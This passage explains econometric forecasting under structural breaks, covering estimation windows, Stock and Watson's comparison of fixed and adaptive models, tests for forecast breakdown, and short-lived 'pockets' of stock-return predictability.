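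Exponential weighting does well throughout because it doesn't require an estimate of where a regime began. But the 5% rate suits changes of this size, and a forecaster has to choose the rate without knowing what changes are coming. Liudas Giraitis, George Kapetanios and Simon Price proposed cross-validation, which means choosing the rate that would have produced the best forecasts in the past. Pesaran and Pick found in 2011 that exponential forecasts are sensitive to this choice, and that averaging over windows beats a single window in almost all cases. In the table, averaging is never the best or the worst rule.

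No window helps much with recurrent switches. The 25-quarter window is even slightly worse than the full sample, because it mixes the states and is still short enough to be noisy. A regression on last quarter's inflation has an added error of about 1.57, compared with 1.37 for the best linear forecast from all past inflation and 0.72 for a forecaster who knew the current state. Recurrent switching therefore calls for a model of the dynamics, and a Markov-switching model is worth the effort mainly when the current state can be clearly identified from the data.

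A lagged dependent variable also limits the forecast error caused by a lasting break. It absorbs the shift, which hides the break in a test but lets the forecast adapt. If the mean jumps by 8 points at the midpoint and the forecaster ignores the jump, using the full-sample average adds 16 to the expected squared error, while a full-sample regression on last quarter's inflation adds only 3.2. With independent noise and a midpoint break, the regression's added error never exceeds the noise variance of 4, however large the jump. This may be one reason Boot and Pick found fewer relevant breaks with six lags than with one.

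### What happened with real series

Stock and Watson (1994), in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, carried out the classic comparison. They took 76 monthly American series from 1959 to 1993 and formed all 5,700 pairs in which one series helps to forecast another. For each pair they compared sixteen models, eight with only the forecast series' own past and eight that added the second series. Each group of eight consisted of:

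- one model with coefficients fixed at their estimates up to the end of 1978
- one re-estimated every month on all the data so far, known as recursive least squares
- two with rolling windows of 120 and 240 months
- four whose coefficients follow random walks with different amounts of drift

They judged the models by their squared errors one month ahead from 1979 onwards.

One version of Nyblom's test rejected constancy at the 10% level in over 70% of the pairs, and the sup-Wald test did so in about 60%. The published version of the paper, *Evidence on structural instability in macroeconomic time series relations*, more cautiously describes the instability as substantial in a significant fraction of cases.

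Yet in 57% of the pairs the most accurate forecast came from a fixed or recursive model. Two-variable models with drifting coefficients were the most accurate in only 10%, usually by small margins, and models with a lot of drift were seldom the best. The recursive two-variable model was within 1.4% of the best squared error in half the pairs and within 8.7% in 99%. Never updating the coefficients was riskier. The fixed single-series model's squared error ranged from 4% below that of its recursive counterpart to 16% above it.

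The adaptive models did about as well in the pairs where a test on the data up to 1978 had detected instability as they did in the other pairs. The test result was therefore of little use for deciding which kind of model to use.

Small amounts of drift could produce this pattern. A test with 420 months of data can detect a change in a coefficient even when tracking that change would improve forecasts by less than estimating from less data would worsen them. The pattern could also arise if the coefficients changed again after 1978 in ways that past changes did not predict. The break-even calculations do not cover this second possibility because they assume that the latest level persists into the forecast period.

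*A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series* is more favourable to break models. It compares models that differ in how breaks arise, how the coefficients behave within each regime, and how likely another break is during the forecast period. Breaks matter for forecasting in the vast majority of the series it examines, but no single model is consistently the best. Stock and Watson also found no consistently best model, with none being the most accurate in more than 17% of the pairs.

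A forecaster with one series and no strong view about the form of change has better reason to combine forecasts from several estimation windows than to choose one window based on a significant test. The case for dropping the data before a break is strongest when the forecaster knows the break date from outside the series, for example because a statistical agency changed how it measures the series.

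### Testing the forecasts themselves

A change in coefficients may not affect forecasts, so a forecaster can instead test whether the forecast errors became larger. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed such a test in 2009. The forecaster estimates the model on the first m observations, forecasts the rest, and compares the average squared error after m with the average squared residual before it. A significant increase signals a forecast breakdown.

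Perron and Yamamoto (2018) point out in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance* that, when the estimation sample is fixed, this is a test for a break in the average loss at date m. It therefore shares the one-break test's weakness against temporary change. If the estimation sample already includes part of the failure, the losses before and after m may look alike.

Two alternative tests can isolate a bad period in the middle of the sample. The double sup-Wald test searches for a break in the losses after m, repeats the search for a range of values of m, and keeps the largest statistic. The total-loss UDmax test applies Bai and Perron's test for up to five breaks to the whole series of losses, for every m in a range.

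The simulations use 150 observations, a model with one lag, and a correction for correlated losses. In the table, the noise variance or the mean changes for the middle third of the sample and then returns to its old value. The table gives shifts in the mean in standard deviations of the noise.

| Temporary change | Giacomini-Rossi, m = 40 | Giacomini-Rossi, m = 100 | Giacomini-Rossi, largest over m | Double sup-Wald | Total-loss UDmax |
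|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (size, nominally 5%) | 13% | 5% | 14% | 9% | 11% |
| Variance doubles | 15% | 50% | 34% | 93% | 90% |
| Mean shifts by 2 | 98% | 5% | 95% | over 99% | 100% |
| Mean shifts by 10 | 2% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 100% |

The original test depends heavily on m, and for m = 40 its power collapses as the failure gets worse. The two new tests detect all three kinds of temporary failure. They reject somewhat too often when nothing has changed, but this cannot explain detection rates of 90% or more.

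Perron and Yamamoto recommend keeping the estimation sample fixed when testing, even though updating it usually gives better forecasts. With a rolling window, the UDmax version detects the shift of 10 standard deviations in only 3% of samples, because the forecasts adapt and the losses spike only briefly. They treat this as a loss of power, but for someone who forecasts with a rolling window it is partly a correct result, since those forecasts did recover quickly. A test with a fixed estimation sample shows whether the old model stopped working, not whether the forecasts in use got worse.

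Their application to US inflation shows that the choice of test can change the conclusion. They use a Phillips curve to forecast monthly inflation from 1959 to 2004, a period that includes the high inflation of the 1970s and the calmer years after the mid-1980s. None of the Giacomini-Rossi tests with a fixed estimation sample rejects constant accuracy. The double sup-Wald test rejects it at the 1% level with or without lagged inflation in the model. The total-loss UDmax test also rejects it, but with lagged inflation its statistic is almost 3,000, so large that the noise estimate may be wrong.

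Tests on losses may also reject because the data became noisier rather than because the equation got worse, and they can miss recurrent switches completely. If inflation switches as in the table of forecasting rules, a forecaster who always predicts its long-run average has an expected squared error of 6 in both states. The expected loss therefore never changes, even though a model of the switches could forecast better.

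### Pockets of predictability

A predictive relation can exist without being useful to a forecaster, and short-lived relations are an extreme case. In 2023, Leland Farmer, Lawrence Schmidt and Allan Timmermann reported that common predictors of US stock returns work in brief "pockets", separated by long periods with little or no predictability. They estimated the coefficients locally in time so that full-sample averaging would not obscure the pockets.

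Nusret Cakici and colleagues later tried to replicate the result and found that the code had used data from after the forecast date in its estimates. When they used only past data, the evidence that an investor could have exploited the pockets largely disappeared. Their criticism concerns real-time forecasts, so it leaves open whether the relation between predictors and returns varied when viewed in hindsight.

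The break-even rule implies that real-time use would be hard even if the code had no errors. Suppose a predictor explains 2% of the variance of monthly returns inside a pocket and none outside it. An estimate from n months inside the pocket has a noncentrality of about 0.02·n, so it beats a forecast of no predictability only after about 50 months. A two-year pocket would end before an estimate from its own data became useful, even if the investor knew when it began.
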